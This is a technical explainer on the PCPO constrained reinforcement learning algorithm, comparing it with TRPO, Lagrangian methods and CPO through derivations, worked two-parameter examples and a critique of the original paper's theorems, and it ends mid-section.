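# Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)

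## What problem was PCPO designed to solve?

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains a controller, such as the software that moves a robot, through trial and error. It is meant for tasks where the controller should earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Tsung-Yen Yang, Karthik Narasimhan and Peter Ramadge of Princeton University and Justinian Rosca of Siemens introduced it in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each PCPO update first raises the reward without regard to the cost, then corrects the result to account for the cost limit.

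### Reward, cost and the limit

A robot arm might learn to assemble parts in a factory where people work nearby. At each time step the arm is in some state (the positions of its joints, the parts and the people) and takes an action (a set of motor commands). Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters, θ. The arm earns a reward for every finished part and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends where people stand.

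Later rewards count for less than immediate ones: the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.995, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 61 percent of its value. Write $J^R(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average, and $J^C(\pi)$ for the total discounted cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then a decision problem of the form

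$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)\le h,$$

where *h* is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard for stating such problems, and they point out that a person has to choose the limit.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. Suppose *h* is 5, and leave discounting aside. Nine episodes of cost 0 and one of cost 50 average 5, so the policy is feasible even though the arm spent fifty time steps among the workers in one episode. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) object in *CAPSULE* that this whole family of methods lets a policy keep producing unsafe actions as long as they are rare on average. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions of the CMDP, which limit the probability of a high total cost, the average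 cost over the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each separate state. PCPO and the method it was designed to improve both limit only the plain average, so neither rules out an occasional very bad episode.

The designer must also supply the cost function. If the cost counts only the steps that the arm itself spends among the workers, a policy that throws parts at them still satisfies the constraint. Ray and colleagues discuss the critique that constrained reinforcement learning therefore only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They respond that cost functions can be learned from human data, as reward functions already are. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. This conjecture is a decent reason to keep cost and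 reward separate, but it doesn't help a designer who has left something out of the cost.

### Trust regions

Even with a good cost function and a sensible limit, the CMDP defines only the goal. It doesn't specify how to get from a bad policy to a good one, or whether the policies along the way are feasible. PCPO takes its basic method for updating the policy from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which has no cost limit.

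TRPO uses episodes run with the current policy to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state. To predict how a changed policy would do, TRPO averages these advantages over the actions the new policy would choose. The prediction would be exact if it also averaged over the states the new policy would visit, but the new policy has not been run yet, so TRPO uses the states the current policy visited. The result is a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's reward from the old policy's data. A small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true reward. It is hard to know how small the step must be, because data from an arm that has stayed near its bench are little help in predicting the reward of a policy that swings it across the room.

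Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began by proving that the true reward never falls if each update maximises the surrogate minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The penalty coefficient is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where ε is the size of the largest advantage. At γ = 0.995 that is roughly 159,000 times ε, which makes the steps too small to be useful.

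Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, averaged over states. The policies within δ of the current one form the trust region, where the algorithm treats the surrogate as reliable. This gives up the strict guarantee, but TRPO with δ = 0.01 solved all four problems in the paper's locomotion experiments. A version with a fixed penalty did well on the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forward, even after a search for its best step size.

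One more ingredient makes the update computable. Ordinary distance between parameters is a poor guide to how much a policy has changed: a small change to one parameter may leave the arm's behaviour as it was, and an equally small change to another may overturn it. The Fisher information matrix *H* accounts for this. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and it converts a small change in parameters into an approximate KL divergence. Let $\theta_k$ be the current parameters and *g* the reward gradient, the direction in which the reward surrogate rises fastest. The TRPO update is then approximately

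$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{T}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta .$$

The expression on the left is the predicted gain in reward. The one on the right is the approximate KL divergence, which makes the trust region an ellipsoid around $\theta_k$. The best step points along $H^{-1}g$ and ends at the edge of the ellipsoid. Inverting $H$ takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters, so TRPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ with the iterative conjugate gradient method. A line search then shortens the step if errors in the approximations made it too long.

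### Putting a price on cost

TRPO does not prevent the robot arm from operating among the workers if it assembles parts faster there. The obvious remedy is to penalize this by training on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a fixed weight. This needs no new algorithm, but a suitable λ is hard to find.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) includes a test that shows how narrow the range of workable penalty weights can be. In its Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost at every step it spends more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre. About four fifths of the circle lies outside that strip, so reward and cost conflict strongly. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot learned to maximise the reward but incurred a very high cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost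 down but never learned to earn any reward. Any fixed weight that balances the two presumably lies between 1 and 5, and a designer could find it only by training repeatedly. Ray and colleagues observe that a desired level of safety cannot be translated into the right weight before training starts. They add that a weight that produces a safe final policy may still permit unsafe ones during training.

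Lagrangian methods let the weight adjust itself. OpenAI, in *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Instead of setting the fine in advance, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Let $b = J^C(\pi_k)-h$ be the current policy's cost minus the limit, which is positive when the policy is over the limit. After each update the weight becomes

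$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\beta b),$$

where β is a learning rate. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

Because the weight responds to violations, it tends to rise too late. In Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian method of Achiam and colleagues stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose sharply, and the weight took time to catch up. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can make the method overcorrect and become too cautious. A high starting weight has a similar drawback. On the tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, a starting value of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but substantially reduced reward. Only the policy at the end of training has any assurance of satisfying the limit. These results come from a handful of tasks, all run by researchers proposing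 an alternative, and Ray and colleagues later found Lagrangian methods better than that alternative at enforcing the limit on a harder set of tasks. Still, the delay is built into the update rule, which changes the weight only after the cost has changed.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The alternative was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the direct predecessor of PCPO. Achiam and colleagues put the cost limit inside the update itself. They built a surrogate for the cost in the same way as for the reward, from cost advantages, and took its gradient *a*. CPO then solves one problem with both conditions in it:

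$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{T}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta,\qquad a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)+b\le 0 .$$

The new condition is a straight-line approximation of the cost limit. The term $a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)$ is the predicted change in cost, and adding *b* gives the predicted excess over the limit after the step. If the robot arm's current cost is 4 and the limit is 5, then *b* is −1 and the step may raise the predicted cost by at most 1. If the current cost is 7, *b* is 2 and the step must lower the predicted cost by at least 2. Geometrically, the update maximizes predicted reward within the part of the ellipsoid on the permitted side of a flat boundary.

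CPO moves in the direction $H^{-1}(g-\lambda a)$, the same direction that a penalty method with weight λ would take. CPO computes λ from scratch at each update, choosing the value that makes the step meet the approximated limit. When the whole trust region is on the safe side of the boundary, λ is zero and the step is the same as TRPO's. With a single cost limit, an exact formula gives both λ and the step, so the extra computation is modest.

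Both conditions are approximations, so the proposed step may violate the more accurate conditions they replace. CPO therefore ends with a backtracking line search, which tries the full step, checks the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. These checks reuse episodes from the current policy, so they can catch an error in the straight-line approximation but not an error in the surrogate itself. An error in the surrogate would appear only when the new policy runs.

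For that reason, Achiam and colleagues added an optional safety margin called cost shaping. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the ant), and added this probability to the cost. With shaping, the arm would start to incur a cost before it reached the workers. Shaping also smooths a cost that is otherwise zero almost everywhere. In their comparison, it brought the true cost closer to the limit, though CPO came close to respecting the limit without it.

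Sometimes no step meets both conditions. A step inside the trust region can reduce the predicted cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^{T}H^{-1}a}$. If *b* is larger than this, no step in the trust region can bring the predicted cost within the limit, and the update problem is infeasible. Suppose that for the robot arm the limit is 5 and the largest possible reduction is 3. From a cost of 7, CPO can return within the limit in one step and use any remaining freedom to raise the reward, but from a cost of 9 it can't return in one step. The problem is therefore infeasible only when the violation is large enough, not whenever the current policy violates the limit, as Yang and colleagues write. Such a large violation can arise from a bad earlier step or from a random initial policy that starts far over the limit.

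In that case CPO falls back on a recovery step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,H^{-1}a,\qquad\text{with}\quad \eta=\sqrt{2\delta/(a^{T}H^{-1}a)} .$$

The factor η scales the step to the edge of the trust region. The step does not include the reward gradient *g*, so it only lowers the cost, and a line search follows as before. If the arm starts at a cost of 20 and each update can remove 3, the cost is still 8 after four updates, and only then can the next update reach the limit of 5. None of those four updates steers the arm towards assembling parts.

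Yang and colleagues object that CPO's recovery rule "may lead to a slow progress in learning constraint-satisfying policies". In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)*, the web page that accompanies the paper, Yang, Rosca and colleagues also call the line search a slow way to satisfy a limit, and they ask for an efficient way back from an infeasible policy. The complaint is fair, but CPO's recovery step already lowers the predicted cost as much as any step inside the trust region can. A method that gets back within the limit in fewer updates therefore has to step outside the trust region. PCPO does so by moving to the nearest policy that meets the approximated limit, however far away that policy is.

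## How does PCPO compute an update, and how does it differ from CPO's?

CPO solves a single problem, in which the step must satisfy both the trust region and the cost limit. PCPO solves two problems in turn, an idea taken from projected gradient descent, a standard method of constrained optimisation that takes a step ignoring the constraint and then moves to the nearest permitted point. With one cost limit, the second problem has a solution however large the violation is. But splitting the problem also changes the step in cases where CPO's problem is feasible, and the change is not always an improvement.

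### The two problems

Write $\bar A^R(\pi)$ and $\bar A^C(\pi)$ for a new policy's average reward and cost advantages, taken as before over the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visited, and $\bar D_{KL}$ for the average KL divergence. The first problem is TRPO's:

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\bar A^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

Its solution is an intermediate policy, hence the half in the index, and PCPO never runs it. The second problem projects this policy onto the set of policies that meet the limit according to the cost surrogate:

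$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;D(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bar A^C(\pi)\le h .$$

Here *D* is a measure of distance, for which Yang and colleagues use either KL divergence, which gives the KL projection, or ordinary distance between parameters, which gives the L2 projection. The second problem does not include the trust region.

The PCPO paper's statement of the projection problem omits the factor 1/(1−γ), which converts an average per time step into a discounted total, the unit in which $J^C$ and *h* are measured. The omission looks like a slip, since the factor appears in the paper's own appendix proof and in the restatements of PCPO in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) and *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022). Code that copied the omission would make the correction far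 too large. At γ = 0.995 the factor is 200, so a policy that was 1 over the limit would get the correction appropriate to one that was 200 over. Omitting the factor from the reward surrogate does no harm, because the first step depends only on the direction of the reward gradient and not on its length.

### Deriving the update

Solving these problems exactly is impractical for a neural network, so PCPO makes the same approximations as CPO. The first problem then becomes the approximate TRPO update, whose solution is $\theta_{k+1/2}$. With *a* as the gradient of the full cost surrogate, factor included, the second becomes

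$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{k+1/2})^{T}L(\theta-\theta_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{T}(\theta-\theta_k)+b\le 0 .$$

The matrix *L* sets the distance. It equals *H* for the KL projection and the identity matrix *I* for the L2 projection.

The TRPO step has the form $cH^{-1}g$ and ends at the edge of the trust region. Its approximate KL divergence, $\tfrac12c^{2}\,g^{T}H^{-1}g$, therefore equals δ, so $c=\sqrt{2\delta/(g^{T}H^{-1}g)}$.

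Next comes a check. The straight-line approximation predicts that the intermediate policy will exceed the limit by

$$e=a^{T}(\theta_{k+1/2}-\theta_k)+b = c\,a^{T}H^{-1}g+b .$$

If *e* is zero or negative, the intermediate policy already meets the approximated limit, so the projection leaves it unchanged and it becomes the new policy.

If *e* is positive, the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary. At that point the gradient of the distance, $L(\theta-\theta_{k+1/2})$, must be a negative multiple of *a*, since otherwise a small move along the boundary would bring the point closer. So the correction is $-\nu L^{-1}a$ for some positive ν. A correction of this form lowers the predicted cost by $\nu\,a^{T}L^{-1}a$, which has to equal *e*, and therefore $\nu=e/(a^{T}L^{-1}a)$. Putting the pieces together, with *c* and *e* as defined above, gives the whole update:

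$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+c\,H^{-1}g-\frac{\max(0,\,e)}{a^{T}L^{-1}a}\,L^{-1}a .$$

Belouadah et al. and Yang, Ji et al. both put a minus sign before the reward step. They define *g* as the gradient of the reward, so the formula as printed would lower the reward. The minus sign would be correct if *g* were the gradient of a loss.

### The training loop

At each iteration, PCPO runs the current policy, estimates *g*, *a*, *H* and *b* from the recorded episodes, applies the formula once and discards the data. Yang and colleagues used between 10,000 and 100,000 time steps per update, depending on the task. They left out the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues had added to CPO as a safety margin.

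Like TRPO and CPO, PCPO avoids inverting *H* by using the conjugate gradient method, which iteratively approximates the vector *x* for which $Hx=a$ and needs only products of *H* with vectors. The KL projection requires two of these calculations, one for $H^{-1}g$ and one for $H^{-1}a$, while the L2 projection requires only the first. To save more time, Yang and colleagues reused the *H* from the reward step in the projection. The projection measures KL divergence from the intermediate policy, so an exact calculation would use the *H* for that policy, but at their small δ the two matrices should be nearly the same.

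The experiments stopped the conjugate gradient method after 10 iterations, which was too few in one task. In Grid, where the policy controls traffic lights, PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. The cause was an ill-conditioned *H*, one whose largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. The conjugate gradient method converges slowly on such a matrix, so its estimate of $H^{-1}a$ was poor. With 20 iterations the error shrank and the policy satisfied the constraint better. The poor estimate probably hurt because a wrong direction takes a longer route to the constraint boundary, and the linear approximation of the constraint gets worse with distance. The linear condition itself can still be met exactly, because a step along any direction *v* that raises the cost can be reversed and scaled until it does so.

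For several cost limits, the PCPO paper suggests alternating projections, which means projecting onto each constraint in turn. Meeting one limit can break another, so the algorithm may have to repeat the cycle. The result satisfies all the limits but is not in general the nearest point that does. If the limits contradict each other, no such point exists. CPO instead solves a small problem with one unknown for each limit and one for the trust region. All the tasks in the PCPO paper have a single limit, so its experiments don't test this extension.

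### A policy exactly at its limit

An example with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=(1,1),\qquad a=(1,2),\qquad \delta=0.1 .$$

The second parameter has the smaller entry in *H*, so it can change twice as much as the first for the same KL divergence. Raising either parameter increases both reward and cost, which puts the two in conflict. Dividing by the entries of *H* gives $H^{-1}g=(1,4)$ and $H^{-1}a=(1,8)$. Three products recur in everything that follows:

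$$q=g^{T}H^{-1}g=5,\qquad r=g^{T}H^{-1}a=9,\qquad S=a^{T}H^{-1}a=17 .$$

The first step is $\sqrt{0.2/5} \times (1, 4) = 0.2 \times (1, 4) = (0.2, 0.8)$. It raises the predicted reward by 1 and the predicted cost by 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8.

Suppose the current policy is exactly at the limit, so *b* = 0 and the whole 1.8 is excess. The KL projection subtracts (1.8/17) × (1, 8) ≈ (0.106, 0.847), which leaves a final step of (0.094, −0.047). The predicted cost no longer changes, but the predicted gain in reward drops from 1 to 0.047.

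CPO's step from the same policy is (0.434, −0.217). It raises the predicted reward by 0.217 and also leaves the predicted cost unchanged. Both steps point in the same direction, along the boundary, but CPO's is 4.6 times as long.

The difference comes from when each method accounts for the constraint. PCPO's first step goes to the edge of the trust region, with nearly all of the movement in the direction that raises the cost. The projection then cancels that part without lengthening the rest, so the final step has an approximate KL divergence of only 0.0047, less than 5 percent of δ. CPO accounts for the constraint boundary before it sets the step length, so it can use the entire δ of 0.1 to move along the boundary.

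### Where the two formulas differ

The same comparison works in general. Suppose that the plain TRPO step would break the approximated limit and that CPO's problem is feasible. Rearranging PCPO's update with the KL projection, and the exact solution that Achiam and colleagues derived for CPO with one limit, puts both steps in the form

$$-\frac{b}{S}H^{-1}a\;+\;t\left(H^{-1}g-\frac{r}{S}H^{-1}a\right).$$

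The first term is the shortest move, measured by *H*, that brings the policy to the boundary. The second is a move along the boundary in the direction that raises the reward fastest, and it leaves the predicted cost alone. Only the number *t* differs:

$$t_{\text{PCPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}},\qquad t_{\text{CPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta-b^{2}/S}{q-r^{2}/S}} .$$

CPO's value of *t* follows from the Pythagorean theorem. The two moves are perpendicular when *H* measures distance, so their squared lengths, $b^2/S$ and $t^2(q-r^2/S)$, must add up to 2δ. PCPO sets *t* in its first step, before it takes the limit into account. In the example, *t* is 0.2 for PCPO and 0.922 for CPO.

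At *b* = 0, the ratio of the two is $\sqrt{1-r^2/(qS)}$, the sine of the angle between the reward and cost gradients, measured using $H^{-1}$. If the gradients are at right angles, the methods take the same step. In the example, the angle is about 12.5 degrees and the ratio is 0.217. The more closely the gradients align, the less PCPO moves when it is at the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues describe PCPO's split as simplifying the update "at the cost of enforcing feasibility only after the reward step". For the KL projection, though, the order of operations matters only through *t*. Whenever the correction is active, PCPO takes exactly the step that CPO would take with a trust region of size

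$$\delta'=\frac{b^{2}}{2S}+\delta\left(1-\frac{r^{2}}{qS}\right).$$

So PCPO with the KL projection amounts to CPO without its line search and with a trust region that changes size at every update. This makes the short step in the first example a weaker objection to PCPO, since the step is more cautious and raising δ would speed up progress along the boundary. But raising δ would also lengthen the steps PCPO takes well inside the limit, where it applies the full TRPO step.

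### A policy far over its limit

If *b* = 4 and everything else stays the same, CPO's problem is infeasible, because predicted cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta S}=\sqrt{3.4}=1.84$ inside the trust region. CPO's recovery step is (−0.108, −0.868), which reduces the violation by 1.84, to 2.16. If the gradients stayed the same, CPO would reach the limit on its third update.

PCPO starts with the same reward step as before, so the intermediate policy exceeds the limit by 1.8 + 4 = 5.8. The correction is 5.8/17 = 0.341 times (1, 8), and the final step is (−0.141, −1.929). In the linear model this removes the whole violation of 4 in one update. Its approximate KL divergence is

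$$\tfrac12\left(0.141^2+\tfrac14\times1.929^2\right)=0.475,$$

almost five times δ. In terms of distance the step is 2.2 times as long as the trust region allows, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

The table gives the results for other values of *b*. CPO's step has an approximate KL divergence of 0.1 in every row.

| *b* | PCPO: predicted change in reward | PCPO: approximate KL divergence | CPO: predicted change in reward |
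|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.000 | 0.100 | +1.000 |
| −1 | +0.576 | 0.034 | +0.712 |
| 0 | +0.047 | 0.005 | +0.217 |
| 1 | −0.482 | 0.034 | −0.347 |
| 4 | −2.071 | 0.475 | −0.976 (recovery step, 2.16 over the limit) |

At *b* = −2, the constraint allows the full TRPO step, so both methods compute the same update. From −1.8 to 1.8, PCPO's step is shorter than CPO's and has a lower predicted reward. Above 1.8, PCPO's step leaves the trust region, and at 1.84 CPO's problem becomes infeasible.

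At *b* = 4, the move to the boundary lowers the predicted reward by 2.118, and the reward step raises it by only 0.047. Yang and colleagues write that the projection lets PCPO improve the reward and satisfy the constraint simultaneously, which can happen but doesn't here. PCPO's advantage is that it reduces the cost faster.

How much faster PCPO recovers from a violation than CPO depends on δ. Each CPO recovery step reduces the violation by $\sqrt{2\delta S}$, while PCPO's correction removes all of *b* whatever δ is. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their experiments. At that value, CPO would need 7 updates to remove the violation of 4 in the example. Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 for every algorithm they compared. CPO would then need 69 updates and PCPO still only one, though that update would have an approximate KL divergence of 0.471, some 4,700 times δ. A comparison that gives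 both methods the same small δ therefore slows CPO's recovery a great deal and PCPO's hardly at all.

### The missing line search

Unlike CPO, PCPO as published does not check its step with a line search. Yang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the projection already satisfies the constraint. But the projection satisfies only a linear approximation of the constraint, and they acknowledge that the real set of permitted policies may not be convex. They argue that a small δ keeps the approximation accurate. This is true for the reward step but not for the correction, whose length depends on *b*. In the example, the KL divergence at *b* = 4 is at least 0.47 whatever the choice of δ.

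They also ran CPO with and without the line search at δ = 0.01. Without it, CPO learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster, but its reward varied much more, especially in the task where a point-shaped robot runs in a circle. They conjecture that the search would matter less at a smaller δ. This is plausible for CPO, because all its steps shrink with δ, but less plausible for PCPO's corrections.

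OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of PCPO that, according to its documentation, passes the computed step to a search routine named after CPO's. If that routine enforces the KL limit, as CPO's search does, it restores the check that PCPO drops and removes much of the difference between the two methods. In the example, multiplying the step by 0.46 brings its approximate KL divergence down to 0.1. The shortened step reduces the violation by 1.83, compared with 1.84 for CPO's recovery step.

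## What do PCPO's theorems guarantee?

PCPO as published runs each new policy without a line search, so any guarantee about that policy has to come from theory. Yang and colleagues state three theorems. Theorem 3.1 bounds how much one update from a feasible policy can lower the reward or exceed the cost limit. Theorem 3.2 does the same for an infeasible policy, and Theorem 4.1 describes where PCPO stops under each of its two projections. Theorem 3.1 holds, apart from a gap in its proof that is easy to close for the linearised problem. Theorems 3.2 and 4.1 each contain a claim that a short calculation contradicts.

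### Updates from a feasible policy

Take any state and average the cost advantages of the actions that the new policy would choose there. The largest absolute value of this average over all states is $\epsilon_C$, and $\epsilon_R$ is the same quantity for the reward. If the current policy is feasible and PCPO uses the KL projection, Theorem 3.1 gives

$$J^R(\pi_{k+1})-J^R(\pi_k)\ge-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J^C(\pi_{k+1})\le h+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

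The proof starts by showing that the new policy stays within a KL divergence of about δ from the current one. The reward step moves the policy at most δ away. The projection step doesn't increase this distance, because the current policy is in the permitted set and projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any point in that set. KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, but the difference is negligible when they are close.

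The rest comes from CPO. Achiam and colleagues proved that for any two policies π and π′,

$$J^R(\pi')-J^R(\pi)\ge\frac{\bar A^R(\pi')}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)} .$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate. The second is the most the surrogate can overstate the gain because it uses the states the old policy visited. A corresponding inequality gives an upper bound on the cost. TRPO's original guarantee used the largest KL divergence in any state, whereas this one uses the average, which trust region methods control in practice.

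The cost bound in Theorem 3.1 holds because the projection keeps the surrogate cost at or below *h*, and the error term, with $\bar D_{KL}\le\delta$, limits how far the true cost can exceed the surrogate. The theorem's bounds are identical to the ones Achiam and colleagues gave for CPO, so PCPO has the same theoretical safety guarantee as CPO when the current policy is feasible.

The reward guarantee also requires that the surrogate reward does not fall. This holds for CPO because keeping the current policy is always an option and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best step gains at least zero. PCPO's final policy doesn't maximise anything, and the projection might in principle remove more reward than the first step added. PCPO's proof drops the surrogate term without ruling this out.

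In the linearised problem it is easy to rule out. Write *q*, *r* and *S* for $g^TH^{-1}g$, $g^TH^{-1}a$ and $a^TH^{-1}a$ as before, and $c=\sqrt{2\delta/q}$ for the factor in the reward step. When the projection changes the policy, the predicted change in reward is

$$c\left(q-\frac{r^2}{S}\right)-\frac{b\,r}{S}.$$

The first term is never negative, because $r^2\le qS$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A feasible policy has *b* ≤ 0, and it needs a correction only if the reward step raises the predicted cost, which means *r* is positive. The second term then can't lower the total either. If no correction is needed, the change is *cq*, which is positive. So the theorem still holds, up to the errors of the linear approximation.

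### How large the permitted overshoot is

At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.0001, the values in PCPO's experiments with the simulated robots, the cost bound allows an overshoot of

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.0002}\times0.995}{0.005^2}\,\epsilon_C\approx563\,\epsilon_C .$$

In the task where a point-shaped robot runs in a circle, the cost limit was 5. The bound guarantees a cost below twice that limit only if $\epsilon_C$ is under 0.009. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, and the bound exceeds this maximum once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.35.

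This is a little too harsh, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. If the KL divergence stayed below δ in every state, $\epsilon_C$ would be at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\approx0.014$ times the largest cost advantage of any action, and the overshoot would be at most about 8 times that advantage. But PCPO limits only the average KL divergence over states, so the policy may change a lot in a rarely visited state, which may well be a dangerous one. No one can compute $\epsilon_C$ before the update either, because it depends on the new policy and on every state, including those missing from the data.

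CPO has the same weakness. Achiam and colleagues chose a trust region for much the same reason as in TRPO. Building the error term into the update would give a real guarantee, but could make the steps very small when γ is close to 1. For both CPO and PCPO, the bound shows that the possible overshoot goes to zero as the step size does. It doesn't guarantee that any particular policy in the experiments meets the constraint.

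### Updates from an infeasible policy

Theorem 3.2 covers the case for which PCPO was designed. It keeps both inequalities and replaces δ with

$$\delta+\frac{b^2}{2\,a^TH^{-1}a}.$$

The extra term is the approximate KL divergence of the shortest move from the current policy to the boundary of the permitted set. The proof derives it using a helper policy, which is the projection of the intermediate policy onto the set of policies whose predicted cost is no higher than the current policy's. The current policy belongs to that set, so the earlier argument puts the helper within δ. Moving from the helper to the actual limit adds at most the extra term. The proof discards the remaining cross term because δ is small. This does no harm in the linearised problem, because when reward and cost conflict, the two moves are perpendicular and the cross term is exactly zero.

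With the extra term, a small δ no longer makes the bound small. In the two-parameter example, where *S* is 17, a violation of 4 makes the extra term 0.47. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.0001, this raises the permitted overshoot from 563$\epsilon_C$ to about 38,600$\epsilon_C$. The guarantee is weaker because PCPO returns to the limit in one update. Achiam and colleagues gave no comparable bound for CPO's recovery step, so the cost bound in Theorem 3.2 is a real addition.

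The reward bound for updates from an infeasible policy is false. The paper justifies it only by referring to the proof of Theorem 3.1, which relies on the surrogate reward not falling, but an update from an infeasible policy often has to lower the surrogate reward.

A small example shows this. There is one state with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other gives neither. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the immediate outcome counts. If the policy chooses the first action with probability *p*, its expected reward and expected cost are both *p*. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and the current policy has *p* = 0.9. The projection must reduce *p* to 0.5 or less, so the reward falls by at least 0.4. But the theorem's bound on the loss has γ as a factor, so the bound is zero here, which would mean that the reward cannot fall.

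This example does not contradict the cost bound. With a single state, the surrogate is exact, and the projected policy's cost of 0.5 satisfies the bound.

The formula for the predicted change in reward also shows how to correct the lower bound. When *b* is positive and reward and cost conflict, the term $-br/S$ is negative, and a correct bound has to subtract its magnitude, which is the reward lost on the shortest move to the boundary. This loss is exactly 0.4 in the one-state problem, with *p* itself as the parameter, and the 2.118 found earlier in the two-parameter example with *b* = 4. So a user who starts PCPO from a policy well over its limit has no guarantee that the reward will not fall, and should expect it to fall if it came from the costly behaviour.

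### Where the two projections stop

Theorem 4.1 compares the KL projection with the L2 projection. It assumes a fixed convex set of permitted parameters and a reward whose gradient changes at a limited rate. According to the theorem, PCPO converges either to a point inside the permitted set or to a point on its boundary where, for some α ≥ 0,

$$g=\alpha a\quad\text{(KL projection)},\qquad H^{-1}g=\alpha a\quad\text{(L2 projection)}.$$

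(The paper writes these conditions for the negative reward, hence with a minus sign.)

The KL condition is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum. If the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction, every small step that raises the reward also raises the cost, so a policy already at the cost limit cannot improve without exceeding it. The L2 condition generally differs. Suppose $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac14)$ and *a* = (1, 2), as in the earlier example, but *g* = (1, ½). Then $H^{-1}g=(1,2)=a$, so at *b* = 0 the L2 projection cancels the reward step exactly and PCPO stops, even though a step of (0.2, −0.1) would raise the predicted reward by 0.15, leave the predicted cost unchanged and stay well inside a trust region of δ = 0.1.

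This happens because the two steps measure distance differently. The reward step uses *H* to choose the best direction, but the L2 projection ignores *H* when it corrects the constraint violation. The two distances agree only in special cases, such as when *H* is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Even the KL condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. The paper's appendix illustrates the theorem by maximising $5x_1^2-x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le-1$, and lists three boundary points where the KL update is supposed to be zero. The reward and constraint gradients point in the same direction at only one of them, (0.25, −1.25), which has the lowest reward on the boundary.

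The word "converges" also overstates what the proof shows. The proof sets the new parameters equal to the old ones and derives what must then be true. This identifies points where the algorithm could stop, but doesn't show that it reaches one. With a fixed δ, PCPO can't stop inside the permitted set, because a step that needs no correction always has an approximate KL divergence of δ, however flat the reward has become. It therefore keeps stepping past the optimum. On the boundary, the KL projection's step does shrink as the gradients align.

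### An L2 step that lowers the reward

The theorem adds a claim about progress. Let *M* be the limit on how fast the reward gradient can change, and suppose that no eigenvalue of *H* exceeds 1. Then an L2 update should raise the reward by at least

$$\left(\frac1c-\frac M2\right)\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2 .$$

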